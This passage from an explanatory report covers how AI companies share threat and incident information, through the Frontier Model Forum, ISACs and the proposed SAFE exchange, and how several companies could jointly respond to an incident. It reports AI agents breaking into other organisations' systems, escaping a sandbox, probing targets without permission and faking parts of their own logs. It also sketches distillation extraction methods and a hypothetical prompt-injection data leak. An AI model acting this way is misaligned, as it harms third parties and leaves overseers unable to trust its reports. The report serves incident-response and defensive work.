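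The FMF's scale is still provisional. The FMF is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, the main requirement for a shared scale. Representatives of all five members other than Meta endorsed the scale in the announcement, though Meta's absence may mean little. The scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, so members still have no published common measure for jailbreaks that help someone make a pathogen. It could settle some arguments over severity, but it won't require anyone to fix anything.

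### What the first year produced

On 16 February 2026, almost a year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for handling "dual-use" prompts in biology and cybersecurity. Such prompts, like a question about how a particular virus spreads, could come from a researcher or an attacker. The guidance may be the most useful result of the first year, because each company would otherwise have to decide alone how to handle these prompts.

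In February the FMF said that sharing had "supported" its members' efforts to make their models safer. By May it said that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It published no new evidence in between. It has not said how many items members shared, how many of the six firms contributed, how long an item took to reach the others, or how many items led to a change. It also hasn't described any improved safeguard, even without naming the company.

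Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a fixed jailbreak could help someone attack a model that still has the flaw. But publishing the number of items shared or the median delivery time wouldn't help an attacker. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the channel carries many items or only a few a year, and they have only the FMF's word that it is a success. The February update also included a promise to say more about the new resources later in the year.

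Outside tests give a rough check on whether sharing leads to stronger safeguards. FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* on 29 July 2026. It failed with Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke the safeguards of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and of Grok 4.5, whose developer is not an FMF member, for under $300 each. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard made up only of defences that other developers already use, which suggests that known defences had not spread to every member 16 months after the agreement. This doesn't show that information sharing failed, because members who know about the same jailbreak can still differ in how much money and inconvenience they will accept to stop it.

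### The distillation case

The best-known use of the FMF's channel concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap versions. The FMF calls distillation adversarial when outsiders do it covertly, often in breach of the developer's terms of use.

*Adversarial Distillation*, which the Frontier Model Forum published on 23 February 2026, describes a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as the main target of distillation. Companies usually hide most of this text. To get at it, someone can ask the model to solve thousands of hard problems and show its working, correct a draft solution, or grade other answers and explain the marks. They then train their own model on the responses.

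A student or researcher might make any of these requests for innocent reasons, so a single request can't identify a distiller. Volume and repetition are better clues, but a group that spread its requests over three companies' services would look less suspicious to each of them. This gives the companies a good technical reason to share what they observe.

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing threat information through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Hindustan Times carried the article as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, says the three firms announced the plan, but Bloomberg did not report an announcement.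 The sharing was limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust rules allowed.

Sharing information about adversarial distillation has a real safety justification. A distilled model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, and if its makers release the weights, anybody can use those abilities and no developer can cut off access. The Frontier Model Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee on 4 June, in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), that any effort to secure critical infrastructure would be ineffective unless it also tackled adversarial distillation. That is an overstatement, since a water company that patches its software is safer regardless of who trained the attacker's model.

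The commercial case is at least as strong. Chinese companies give away models that compete with products on which US companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions in annual profit, though Bloomberg got that estimate from one anonymous source. OpenAI made a commercial complaint to Congress in February, accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work.

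The sharing served both safety and commercial interests, though commercial interest probably did more to start it. Distillation became a leading worry for these companies after DeepSeek's R1 model unsettled the industry in early 2025. The safety argument also applies to any capable model with downloadable weights, including those released by Meta, a member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The three companies have not shown how far Chinese progress depends on distillation, so outsiders can't judge how much the effort improves safety. The list of permitted uses doesn't help separate the motives, because blocking a distiller's account protects both the public and the company's revenue.

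Mixed motives are no reason to object to the sharing, and a commercial stake gives members a reason to keep using the channel. Members lose nothing by admitting they are victims of distillation, but they have far less reason to tell competitors when their own agents did the damage, as in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases. A voluntary agreement lets each company decide whether to disclose such incidents.

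### Six members and everyone else

The FMF deliberately keeps the agreement narrow. It argues that a short list of well-defined risks brings together the teams who build the fixes, gives them information they can act on, and keeps companies taking part. It believes that under a vaguer mandate, members would receive too much low-value material, and people who needed a warning might not get one because nobody had the job of sending it. Meserole made a similar point to Congress when he asked for "signal rather than volume".

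The argument for limiting who receives threat information is persuasive for jailbreaks, because a working recipe sent to thousands of companies would leak, and most deployers couldn't retrain the model anyway. It is much less persuasive for warnings. Hugging Face needed to know that the agents were OpenAI's and which accounts they were using. Sharing that would have revealed few secrets, since Hugging Face didn't need to know how the agents reasoned or what their weights were.

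Hosting platforms, tool suppliers, most deployers, smaller developers and every Chinese laboratory are outside the agreement. If the FMF is right that distilled models lack safeguards, Chinese developers of such models may have the most to learn from its members' jailbreak findings. But Anthropic has publicly accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its model, and FMF members seem unlikely to send them security advice.

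The FMF could share threat information with more companies without giving all of it to everyone. Its 2025 proposal on biological safety tests already sorts results into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those to keep private. A similar scheme for threats could keep the full details among the developers and send a short alert to whichever company is in danger.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) planned to try voluntary sharing of threat information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it repeated that it was working on this. By late November it did not appear to have announced a new member or the start of the trial. In June, Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. This is sensible advice, but it also favours the FMF, which runs one of those channels. Meanwhile, three FMF members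 have gone ahead with plans for a separate body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The agreement does not cover joint handling of an incident, even among the six members. The permitted use that the FMF calls "incident response" covers working out procedures and countermeasures in advance. The FMF also told a NIST workshop in May that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. It has not publicly described an emergency contact list, a duty to warn other members or a joint team. A member that lost control of its agents could use the channel to describe what had happened, but it would have to arrange the rest of the response itself.

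## How can cloud providers and deployers join in monitoring and sharing?

Hugging Face, Modal's customer and Services Australia could not have used the Frontier Model Forum's channel, which serves only its members. To join in, organisations like these need to notice AI incidents in their own records and have somewhere to report them.

### What one company's monitoring misses

Developers' automated checks on their own services raise many alerts that people then have to review, and Sidhu and colleagues expect this burden may become harder to manage as systems grow.

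A cloud provider's monitoring also has gaps. Ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, which summarises the conclusions of more than 400 participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026. For example, an agent that logs in with a stolen but valid token and downloads a file looks like a customer downloading a file.

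Sometimes it is network monitoring that detects an incident. In a comment on an essay on the technology site CircleID, Justin Philip Flores recounts how a cloud firewall caught an agent called ROME acting outside its bounds while the Chinese company Alibaba was training it. The training team took the activity for a conventional security incident, and traced it to their own agent only after matching the firewall's timestamps against the training records. In the July break-in, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to do the same kind of matching across two companies.

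Deployers are often the first to hear about harm. If a bank's chatbot starts giving customers bad advice, the bank may get complaints before any classifier flags a problem. But the bank will struggle to find the cause, because the developer may have updated the model, bank staff may have changed the chatbot's instructions, or an attacker may have planted text in a document the chatbot reads. Participants at the NIST workshop stressed the need for detailed records of which models, agents, data sources and outside suppliers an organisation uses. They also wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification and suppliers' duties.

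A contract term is probably the easiest way for a deployer to take part in sharing incident information. It can require the developer or reseller to tell the deployer about incidents and to name a contact to whom the deployer can report them. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so Services Australia would have needed one with OpenAI, whose agent visited its website uninvited.

It's hard to measure how much automated monitoring misses. The earlier figure that people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which covers only Microsoft, from June 2020 to February 2024. The researchers, many of them Microsoft employees, collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from the company's internal database and selected those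 that belonged to an AI service or had a word such as "GPT" in the title. They compared these with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services, where people reported only 13.7% of incidents.

Part of that gap reflects how new the AI services were. Almost half (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from tools built for other purposes. The AI monitors also raised more false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

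The study offers little evidence about misuse. "People" includes Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, so 38.3% is not the share that outsiders caught. In the sample of serious incidents that the researchers examined closely, 49.8% were slow or failing services, 35.7% were failed deployments and 3.8% were faulty content filters. The database holds only incidents that somebody noticed, and it ends more than two years before the agent attacks of 2026. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), a later study by Microsoft engineers, tested its classification on 156 serious incidents, but it also concerns reliability.

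Users often identified the cases in which the service ran normally but the model gave bad answers. Those cases are the closest to the harms discussed here, and deployers that sell AI to the public are well placed to collect them.

### Pooling signals from several companies

Some misuse is invisible to any company acting alone. In an example with invented numbers, three AI providers each send an account to a human reviewer when it makes 50 suspicious requests in a week, such as requests for help finding weaknesses in a company's network. One attacker opens an account with each provider and makes 40 such requests from each account that week.

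| Where the requests are counted | Attacker's suspicious requests in the week | Alert threshold | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 40 | 50 | No |
| Provider B | 40 | 50 | No |
| Provider C | 40 | 50 | No |
| All three, pooled | 120 | 100 | Yes |

The pool catches the attacker only if the providers also send something that shows the three accounts belong to the same person, such as a payment card or network address. An attacker who uses a different card and address for each account still shows up as three people with 40 requests each.

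Pooling also increases false alarms. Suppose 20,000 honest customers use all three providers, and 1% of them, mostly professional security testers, make more than 100 suspicious requests in total but fewer than 50 with each provider. The pool flags those 200 people along with the attacker. At half an hour per case, reviewers would need about 100 hours to find one attacker. Links based on network addresses add more false alarms, because 30 students behind one university address who each make four harmless requests also total 120. Raising the pooled threshold to 115 would clear some of the testers, but an attacker who made 38 requests with each provider would then go undetected.

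Privacy may be the bigger obstacle. Since the attacker stayed below every company's threshold, the providers can't limit the pool to accounts they already suspect. None of them knows which of its customers also use the other two, so each would have to submit every account that made even one suspicious request. Most of those people haven't broken any company's rules.

Companies can reduce this loss of privacy but not eliminate it. They can all use the same secret method to replace names with codes, so that accounts can be matched in the pool without revealing names. But anyone who obtains the method can run a list of known email addresses through it and see which ones match. Sidhu and colleagues also point to research on attacks that undo this kind of protection. Alternatively, the companies could submit only accounts with at least 25 suspicious requests, which would keep most customers out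 of the pool, but an attacker could stay under that threshold by making 24 requests with each of five providers.

Pooling works much better for rare, specific clues than for request counts. A server name, a stolen token or an unusual malicious file produces few false matches and reveals little about ordinary customers. The evidence that connected OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack was of this kind. Request counts are still useful, notably against covert distillation, where volume is the main sign, but companies need a good reason to accept the drawbacks of pooling them.

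### Public incident databases

Public databases avoid the privacy problem by collecting only information that is already public. They differ mainly in how they find cases. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and encourages them with a leaderboard of contributors. AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies, also takes public submissions. The OECD's monitor finds cases in news media that the OECD considers reputable.

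As a result, all three depend on someone outside the company finding out. AIAAIC's definition of an incident requires that the event "becomes public". The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, but a company that stops its own agent before it causes harm has no reason to tell the press. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but that no widely adopted system does so for AI.

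It is also hard to count the incidents in these databases. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure, or one model's harm across many separate deployments, is one incident or many. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations could be one entry or more than 100, and that choice would greatly change a chart of incidents per year. The AI Incident Database sensibly hosts several classification schemes for different questions, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. Anyone using it to compare causes is therefore working with a partial sample.

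The information that does come out arrives late. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, keeps a ledger of cases in which agents caused harm their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 cases at the end of October, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. The true delay is probably longer, because the median leaves out cases that companies have not disclosed.

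Databases with these limits can help a hospital decide which kinds of AI product to avoid, or help a researcher spot a pattern over several years, but they can't warn a company that an agent is about to enter its systems.

### How an ISAC works

Other industries share urgent warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), member-run bodies that exchange threat information within a sector. The model dates from 1998, when a US presidential directive encouraged the owners of critical infrastructure to set them up. Banks opened one the following year, and sectors from electricity to health care now have their own.

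Most ISACs are non-profits. They vet applicants and bind members to confidentiality. Members typically pay annual dues that rise with company size, and the dues fund a secure portal and a staff of analysts.

The ISAC's analysts do much of the work that makes sharing possible. Suppose a hosting platform discovers an intruder using stolen tokens and sends the ISAC the names of the servers the intruder connected from. An analyst checks whether the details are plausible, compares them with other members' reports, removes anything that identifies the platform and sends an alert to members, who search their own logs for the same names. If a second company finds a match, it can tell the analyst, who can put the two in touch if both agree.

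Removing the sender's name matters because a company that reports an intrusion under its own name admits a weakness to its competitors. But recipients of an anonymous report can't judge how reliable the sender is, so they have to trust the analyst's judgement.

Messages also carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard for how widely recipients may share them. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the standard. The examples in this table are illustrative.

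| Label | Who may see the message | Example from an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The name of a company whose agents are attacking others at this moment |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Internal server names found among an intruder's files |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, if they need to know | A warning that customers should replace certain access tokens |
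| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | A description of how agents escaped from a common type of sandbox |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to install a security update |

The sender chooses the label, and the system relies on recipients to respect it. The difference between the two amber labels matters for deployers because few small businesses that use an AI model will ever pay dues to an ISAC or employ someone to read its alerts. Under plain TLP:AMBER, a cloud provider that belongs to an ISAC may pass a warning to the customers who need it. Cloud providers are well placed to do this because they already have their customers' contact details and can switch off a vulnerable service themselves if the customer doesn't respond.

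An ISAC reaches only its members and, through them, their clients. OpenAI and Hugging Face would both have had to join the same ISAC for an alert to link them in July.

### A new ISAC or an old one?

Many experts want some channel of this sort. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. It ranks information and incident sharing second among the most important areas for AI security, but sixth for cost-effectiveness. Shared playbooks for responding to incidents rank third for cost-effectiveness. Three of its authors work for Irregular, the testing firm involved in one of Anthropic's escapes, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could bring the firm business. This applies more to the proposals on testing and auditing than to the one on sharing.

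In July 2025 the US government proposed a dedicated AI-ISAC. The IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry, argued against it in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. According to the paper, attackers use AI as one tool among many, and nobody has set up a separate ISAC for phishing or custom malware. An ISAC is supposed to look at all the threats to its members together. The IT-ISAC already runs forums on AI threats, existing ISACs exchange information through a national council, and the government could send them its intelligence on AI threats today.

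This argument is persuasive when criminals use AI to attack ordinary companies. A hospital facing AI-written phishing emails needs advice from people who understand hospitals, and a second subscription would mostly bring it duplicate alerts. The IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre would compete with it for members and attention, but its point about duplication still holds.

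The argument for using existing ISACs is weaker when the AI system itself goes wrong. The IT-ISAC describes threat sharing as a way to understand adversaries and their methods. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no adversary behind them, and the useful information was how a test was set up and which controls had failed. Threat intelligence is even less relevant when a flattering chatbot harms a user. Existing ISACs could learn to handle such cases, but they would need analysts who can read a model's activity records and reports from developers, who hold most of the evidence.

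A private AI-ISAC, launched in October 2025, is an attempt at a dedicated centre. Its main advantage is that companies from different sectors, such as a developer, a cloud provider and a bank, can all be members. That mix is also the main difficulty, because the developer wants to hear about jailbreaks while the bank wants to know whether to switch off its chatbot. A single stream of alerts would send both of them material meant for someone else. The AI-ISAC was nine months old when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and the companies' accounts of the attack do not mention the centre.

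Telecom companies offer another model, the C2 ISAC, an information-sharing centre they formed in May 2026. Companies that run similar networks and face similar intruders can usually act on each other's alerts with little translation. Among AI companies, cloud providers are most like telecom companies, because a handful of large firms rent out much the same kind of computing power and the same customer can move from one to another. An ISAC for cloud providers might be the easiest to start, and each member could relay the group's warnings to thousands of deployers. But a cloud provider often can't see what a model is doing, so the group would still need a way to ask developers about that.

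### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most detailed proposal for AI, a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), covers the whole supply chain. The Open Secure AI Alliance published it on 4 August 2026. Nvidia, the chip maker, had launched the alliance on 27 July to develop open security tools for AI, six days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes an exchange for sharing lessons from AI security incidents, which companies now investigate internally without passing on what they learn. Under SAFE, companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and the exchange would make sure that affected organisations heard about them. Members would look for controls that keep failing and turn the results into advice that others can apply and check. The exchange could also publish reusable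 tests, detection rules and recommended settings. The foundation emphasises learning and explicitly plays down blame and enforcement.

The drafters included Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face, a victim of the July attack. According to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, the alliance had more than 120 member organisations by that day, including Amazon, which had just joined.

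The proposed participants in SAFE include model developers, deployers, business customers, independent researchers, operators of critical infrastructure, and providers of testing, hosting, cloud services and tools, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

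Joining would be voluntary, but members would accept a duty to report when an AI system:

- accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission

Members would also have to report certain near misses. These triggers are much easier to apply than the deception clause in California's law because they do not depend on the agent's intent. The draft states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company would also have to report when its agent mistook a real environment for a simulation, as in the test that Anthropic ran with Irregular.

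According to Axios, a member would warn affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days. The member would publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would also have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, and that security, legal and investigative constraints could hold back the 30-day report.

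Members would also have to keep the evidence, including prompts, logs of the agent's actions, the tools it called, and its credentials and permissions. Reviewers would ask whether a cloud, testing, data or tool supplier had undermined a control the company relied on. If an agent had reached real systems by accident, SAFE might recommend blocking outgoing network traffic by default, limiting agents to a list of approved targets, and stopping them automatically when their permissions are unclear.

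### Near misses and the aviation model

SAFE's designers took the idea from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots confidentially report mistakes and close calls to NASA. Near misses are worth collecting because they are more common than disasters and reveal the same weaknesses. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, argues that they will be SAFE's most valuable material. Nobody publishes an agent's failed attempts to get past a barrier, though companies running similar agents need to know about them. He adds that the existing system for software flaws doesn't fit, because an agent may misbehave without there being a flaw to patch.

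Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and has access to everything the agent does, would serve as the flight recorder. The comparison confuses voluntary reporting with accident investigation. Pilots who write to NASA describe what happened in their own words. Flight recorders are mainly important in accident investigations, which a separate US agency runs with legal powers to demand evidence. SAFE would ask companies to volunteer the equivalent of the recorder's data, which is much more than pilots give NASA. The agent also must not be able to alter the recorder, since METR found that the agents in the July attack had faked parts of their own logs.

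*Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID essay by the pilot and former United Nations official Gabriel Accascina, identifies a more serious difference. Accascina once reported himself to NASA after a garbled radio call led him to fly into restricted airspace. He did so because NASA could not punish him, had no commercial stake and protected his identity, and because reporting promptly gave him limited immunity. SAFE has no public body in NASA's role. Axios reports that it also has no formal safe harbour, so a company's report could be used as evidence against it. Julien Soriano, Nvidia's deputy security chief, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share, but he was speaking a week after the draft came out, before any company had to submit an embarrassing report.

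Reporting systems can work without immunity, and enforcement is only one of the things that make them useful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares reporting in nine safety-critical industries and treats the anonymity of reporters, the enforcement of reporting and what happens after a report as separate choices. SAFE has chosen confidentiality with little enforcement, so its success will depend heavily on whether members think the advice they get back is worth the risk of reporting.

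Accascina also worries that only members will learn the lessons while everyone else repeats the mistakes. He proposes keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default, with narrow exceptions that someone outside the company involved can review. This seems right, and it would put little burden on SAFE. Many small deployers will never join, so the published lessons may be all they ever see of the exchange.

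### Would SAFE have helped in 2026?

The Medicare case offers a rough test of SAFE's deadlines. OpenAI had a written record of the intrusion by 12 August. If SAFE had existed with OpenAI as a member, and the clock had started that day, OpenAI's confidential report would have been due on 18 August and a preliminary public account by 11 September. Services Australia actually heard on 10 September and the public on 24 September.

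Telling the victim was the step that went most wrong, and it has the vaguest deadline in the draft, "as soon as possible". The 72-hour limit protects customers, and Services Australia was not an OpenAI customer. Once the report came in, the exchange could have checked that OpenAI had warned the agency. A fixed deadline for first notifying any victim would be better still.

In the Hugging Face case, SAFE's deadlines would have changed little once OpenAI had made the connection. SAFE might have helped earlier, because what OpenAI's staff saw in late May could have counted as a near miss. A report then might have prompted outsiders to ask questions that OpenAI's staff didn't, but someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise the event as worth reporting.

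### Who has joined SAFE's alliance

SAFE remains a proposal. On 2 September the Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, which should reduce suspicion that Nvidia runs the alliance for its own benefit. At the time, the alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as a request for comments. By late November the exchange did not appear to have started operating.

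Some suspicion of the alliance is reasonable, because Nvidia sells chips to companies that build on open models and the alliance promotes open models on security grounds. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said the alliance was formed partly to get ahead of the debate in Washington over new AI laws, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). SAFE's draft at least applies the same process to open and proprietary systems.

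The larger problem is that several major AI developers have not joined the alliance. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not members, and in October Tech.eu found them still absent, along with Meta. Asked why OpenAI was not a member, Weatherford said that the Linux Foundation was vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds" of companies, but he did not say whether OpenAI was in it. He conceded that companies would always ask whether sharing was in their own interest.

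Two members of the Frontier Model Forum, the large cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft, do belong to the alliance. They could pass warnings between the developers' private channel and the wider group, as far as the Forum's confidentiality rules allow.

Flores, the reader who described the ROME case, doubts that SAFE can do much while it depends on AI companies volunteering evidence. He points out that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray off course without the pilot's help, but nobody has that view of an AI company's agents. Cloud and hosting companies come closest. Hugging Face could presumably report an intrusion to SAFE even if the company behind it wasn't a member, and so could a cloud provider that saw strange traffic leaving a customer's machines. If enough of them did this, AI developers would have a practical reason to join, because other companies would already be discussing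 their agents without them.

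## How do several companies run one response?

A joint response starts when one company warns another. The companies that hold the evidence and the controls then have to stop the harm together, though none of them is in charge of the others. The response has eight steps: first notice, confirming contact, agreeing who leads, preserving evidence, containment, informing those affected, recovery and a joint review. In a live attack several steps overlap, and no one should delay containment to finish the earlier ones.

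### From first notice to joint review

The company that notices the problem first alerts the others. This is often a deployer or hosting platform, because the harm shows up there. Staff lose time wondering whether an event is serious enough to mention to another company, or waiting until they fully understand it. Partners can reduce these delays by agreeing on severity levels. For example, an attack in progress might require a phone call within an hour, while a flaw that nobody has yet exploited might require a message within a day. The sender can keep the first notice short, covering what they saw, when, on which system, and whose model seems to be involved.

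The notice then has to reach somebody who can act on it and check that it is genuine, because a fraudster could also phone to say that a company's agents are attacking someone and ask for account details. The recipient should therefore call back on a number it already has. A contact list makes this possible if it names a role that somebody covers day and night, and gives a second channel in case an intruder is reading the company's email. The list needs testing every few months because people change jobs. It is probably the cheapest preparation, and competitors can join one without revealing anything sensitive.

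Agreeing who leads is harder, because companies don't want a rival running an inquiry into their product. It helps to limit the leader to maintaining a shared timeline, running the calls and chasing late answers, while each company still decides what to do with its own systems. Companies can also agree on a default leader in advance. A cloud provider is a natural choice when it has contracts with most of those involved. But some cloud providers also sell their own models, and a competing developer may refuse to send them details of a weakness, so companies should also agree on a neutral substitute.

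Every company with relevant logs has to preserve them, and some evidence disappears quickly. Many systems delete old logs automatically, and rebuilding a damaged server can wipe out an intruder's traces. With AI, a developer may also replace the model within days, after which nobody can rerun the event on the version that caused it. A contract can require each party to stop deleting logs as soon as it receives notice, and to record the model version, its instructions, its tool calls and the exact times. Privacy law may limit what companies can hand over, so the contract should also list what they may exchange.

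Each company then contains the part of the incident on its own systems. The companies may disagree about how far to go, since a provider that switches off a model also cuts off thousands of customers who have had no trouble. Contracts can settle who may switch off what without asking, and who pays for a false alarm. The companies can test these arrangements by playing through an invented incident. They might find, for example, that only one engineer can operate the switch, so nobody can use it when she is away.

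The company that already deals with the affected people is usually the best one to inform them. Lawyers can hold up the announcement over its wording, and each company may prefer that another go first. Companies can reduce these delays by preparing a template and agreeing on the order of publication beforehand. When an agent breaks into the systems of a third party with no ties to the companies, as in the Medicare case, the company whose agent did it should have to notify the victim.

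During recovery, the companies replace stolen credentials, repair what failed and restart their systems. They may restart too soon, as OpenAI did with its tests in July. Partners can agree in advance on a check that a system must pass before it restarts. Afterwards they should review the response together, preferably with an outsider. Companies fear that a frank review will become evidence in court, so it is better to settle its scope and the outsider's access before anyone knows who will look bad.

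### Disclosure when many companies share a flaw

When an incident exposes a flaw that attackers could use elsewhere, the companies also have to decide who learns of it and when. Coordinated disclosure, the custom OpenAI followed in warning JFrog, often includes an embargo, in which those who know of the flaw agree not to publish it while they prepare a fix. Art Manion managed vulnerability analysis at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled tens of thousands of disclosures over 30 years. In *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, Manion (2018) told a US Senate committee that he considered disclosure between one finder and one vendor largely solved, but that disclosure among many vendors "remains unsolved".

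The finder usually notifies companies in supply-chain order, starting with those that made the flawed part, then those that build it into their products. In rare cases, notice also goes to large service providers and operators of critical infrastructure before publication. These companies work at different speeds. The first to finish its fix wants to release it, which reveals the flaw to attackers while the others are still working. Coordinators therefore sometimes hold back notice from a company whose policy is to publish quickly. Manion also advises shorter embargoes when more people know about the flaw, because a leak becomes more likely.

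AI makes each part of this harder. Someone who finds a jailbreak on one model may not know how many others it works on, and each developer has to build and test its own defence. A reworded attack can get past new training or filters, so there may be no finished patch to mark the end of the embargo. The companies instead need a fixed date, or a target such as cutting the attack's success rate below 5%. Because the text of a jailbreak is often the whole attack, the public notice can describe the effect and the countermeasure but leave out the wording.

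Nobody can recall released weights, so every downloaded copy keeps the flaw unless its owner acts. This matters more for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. Keeping a jailbreak on a downloadable model secret does little good, because anyone who wants harmful answers can retrain their own copy to remove its safeguards. With prompt injection, the person running the model is the victim and would gladly install a filter, so the developer should have one ready to download when the embargo ends. The hosting platform can put a warning on the model's page, but it may not be able to reach everybody who has a copy.

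Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a disclosure system for AI modelled on the one for software. Outside researchers would report flaws, including unsafe behaviour as well as security holes, on a standard form that identifies the system and version, describes the flaw and helps the recipient judge its seriousness. Developers would run programmes to receive these reports and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass each report on to all the companies the flaw might affect.

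With the centre, a researcher whose jailbreak works on five models would no longer have to find five contacts and persuade five companies. But the centre would hold a large collection of working attacks, which would make it a target, and it could not force a developer to fix anything. Manion also doubts that a single global coordinator could handle nearly every case with many parties, and suggests a more formal network of coordinators instead. For AI, the standard form looks like the best place to start, because developers could adopt it without waiting for anyone to fund a centre, and a network could use it too.

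### A worked case

In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses an AI assistant to read claims and send emails. The assistant runs on Developer A's model, with Developer B's as a backup, and the insurer rents both through one cloud provider. An employee notices that the assistant has emailed a customer's file to a stranger. The stranger had hidden instructions in a document attached to a claim, and the assistant followed them.

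| Hour | What happens | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The insurer's security team rates the incident at the highest level because customer data has left the company | Agreed severity levels |
| 1 | The insurer turns off the assistant's email access and saves the document, the logs and the model version | A separate switch for each tool |
| 2 | The insurer phones the cloud provider, which rings back to confirm the call | An emergency number in the contract |
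| 4 | Using invented customer data, the insurer finds that the trick works on Developer B's model too | Permission to run such tests |
| 5 | The cloud provider takes the lead and sends the document, without customer data, to both developers | A default rule on who leads |
| 9 | Developer A reproduces the fault; Developer B fails because it tried a newer version of its model | — |
| 12 | Developer B succeeds with the version the insurer recorded | A clause on preserving evidence |
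| 20 | The cloud provider starts screening documents sent to either model for this kind of hidden instruction | A clause allowing emergency filters |
| 24 | The four companies agree to an embargo until hour 168, ending early if anyone sees another attack | A standard embargo text |
| 30 | The cloud provider advises customers with similar assistants to turn off outgoing email, without revealing the trick | Records of which customers use such tools |
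| 48 | The insurer informs the customer whose file leaked and its regulator | A prepared notice |
| 72 | Developer A's improved filter meets the agreed target | A shared set of test attacks |
| 120 | Developer B's filter meets it | The same tests |
| 168 | The companies publish a joint notice | An agreed order of publication |
| 336 | They hold a joint review | Agreed scope and access |

The early calls save the most time. If the insurer had written to a public inbox at hour 2, and the provider had taken 36 hours to read the message, as Services Australia did, the developers would have heard at hour 41 instead of hour 5. Without an embargo, Developer A might have announced its fix at hour 72, two days before Developer B's customers had the same protection.

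The developers might also object that the insurer should never have let the assistant send customer files to outside addresses. Good permissions would indeed have prevented the leak. But other customers have probably made the same mistake, so the companies should deal with the flaw first and argue about blame at the review.

### The Conficker Working Group

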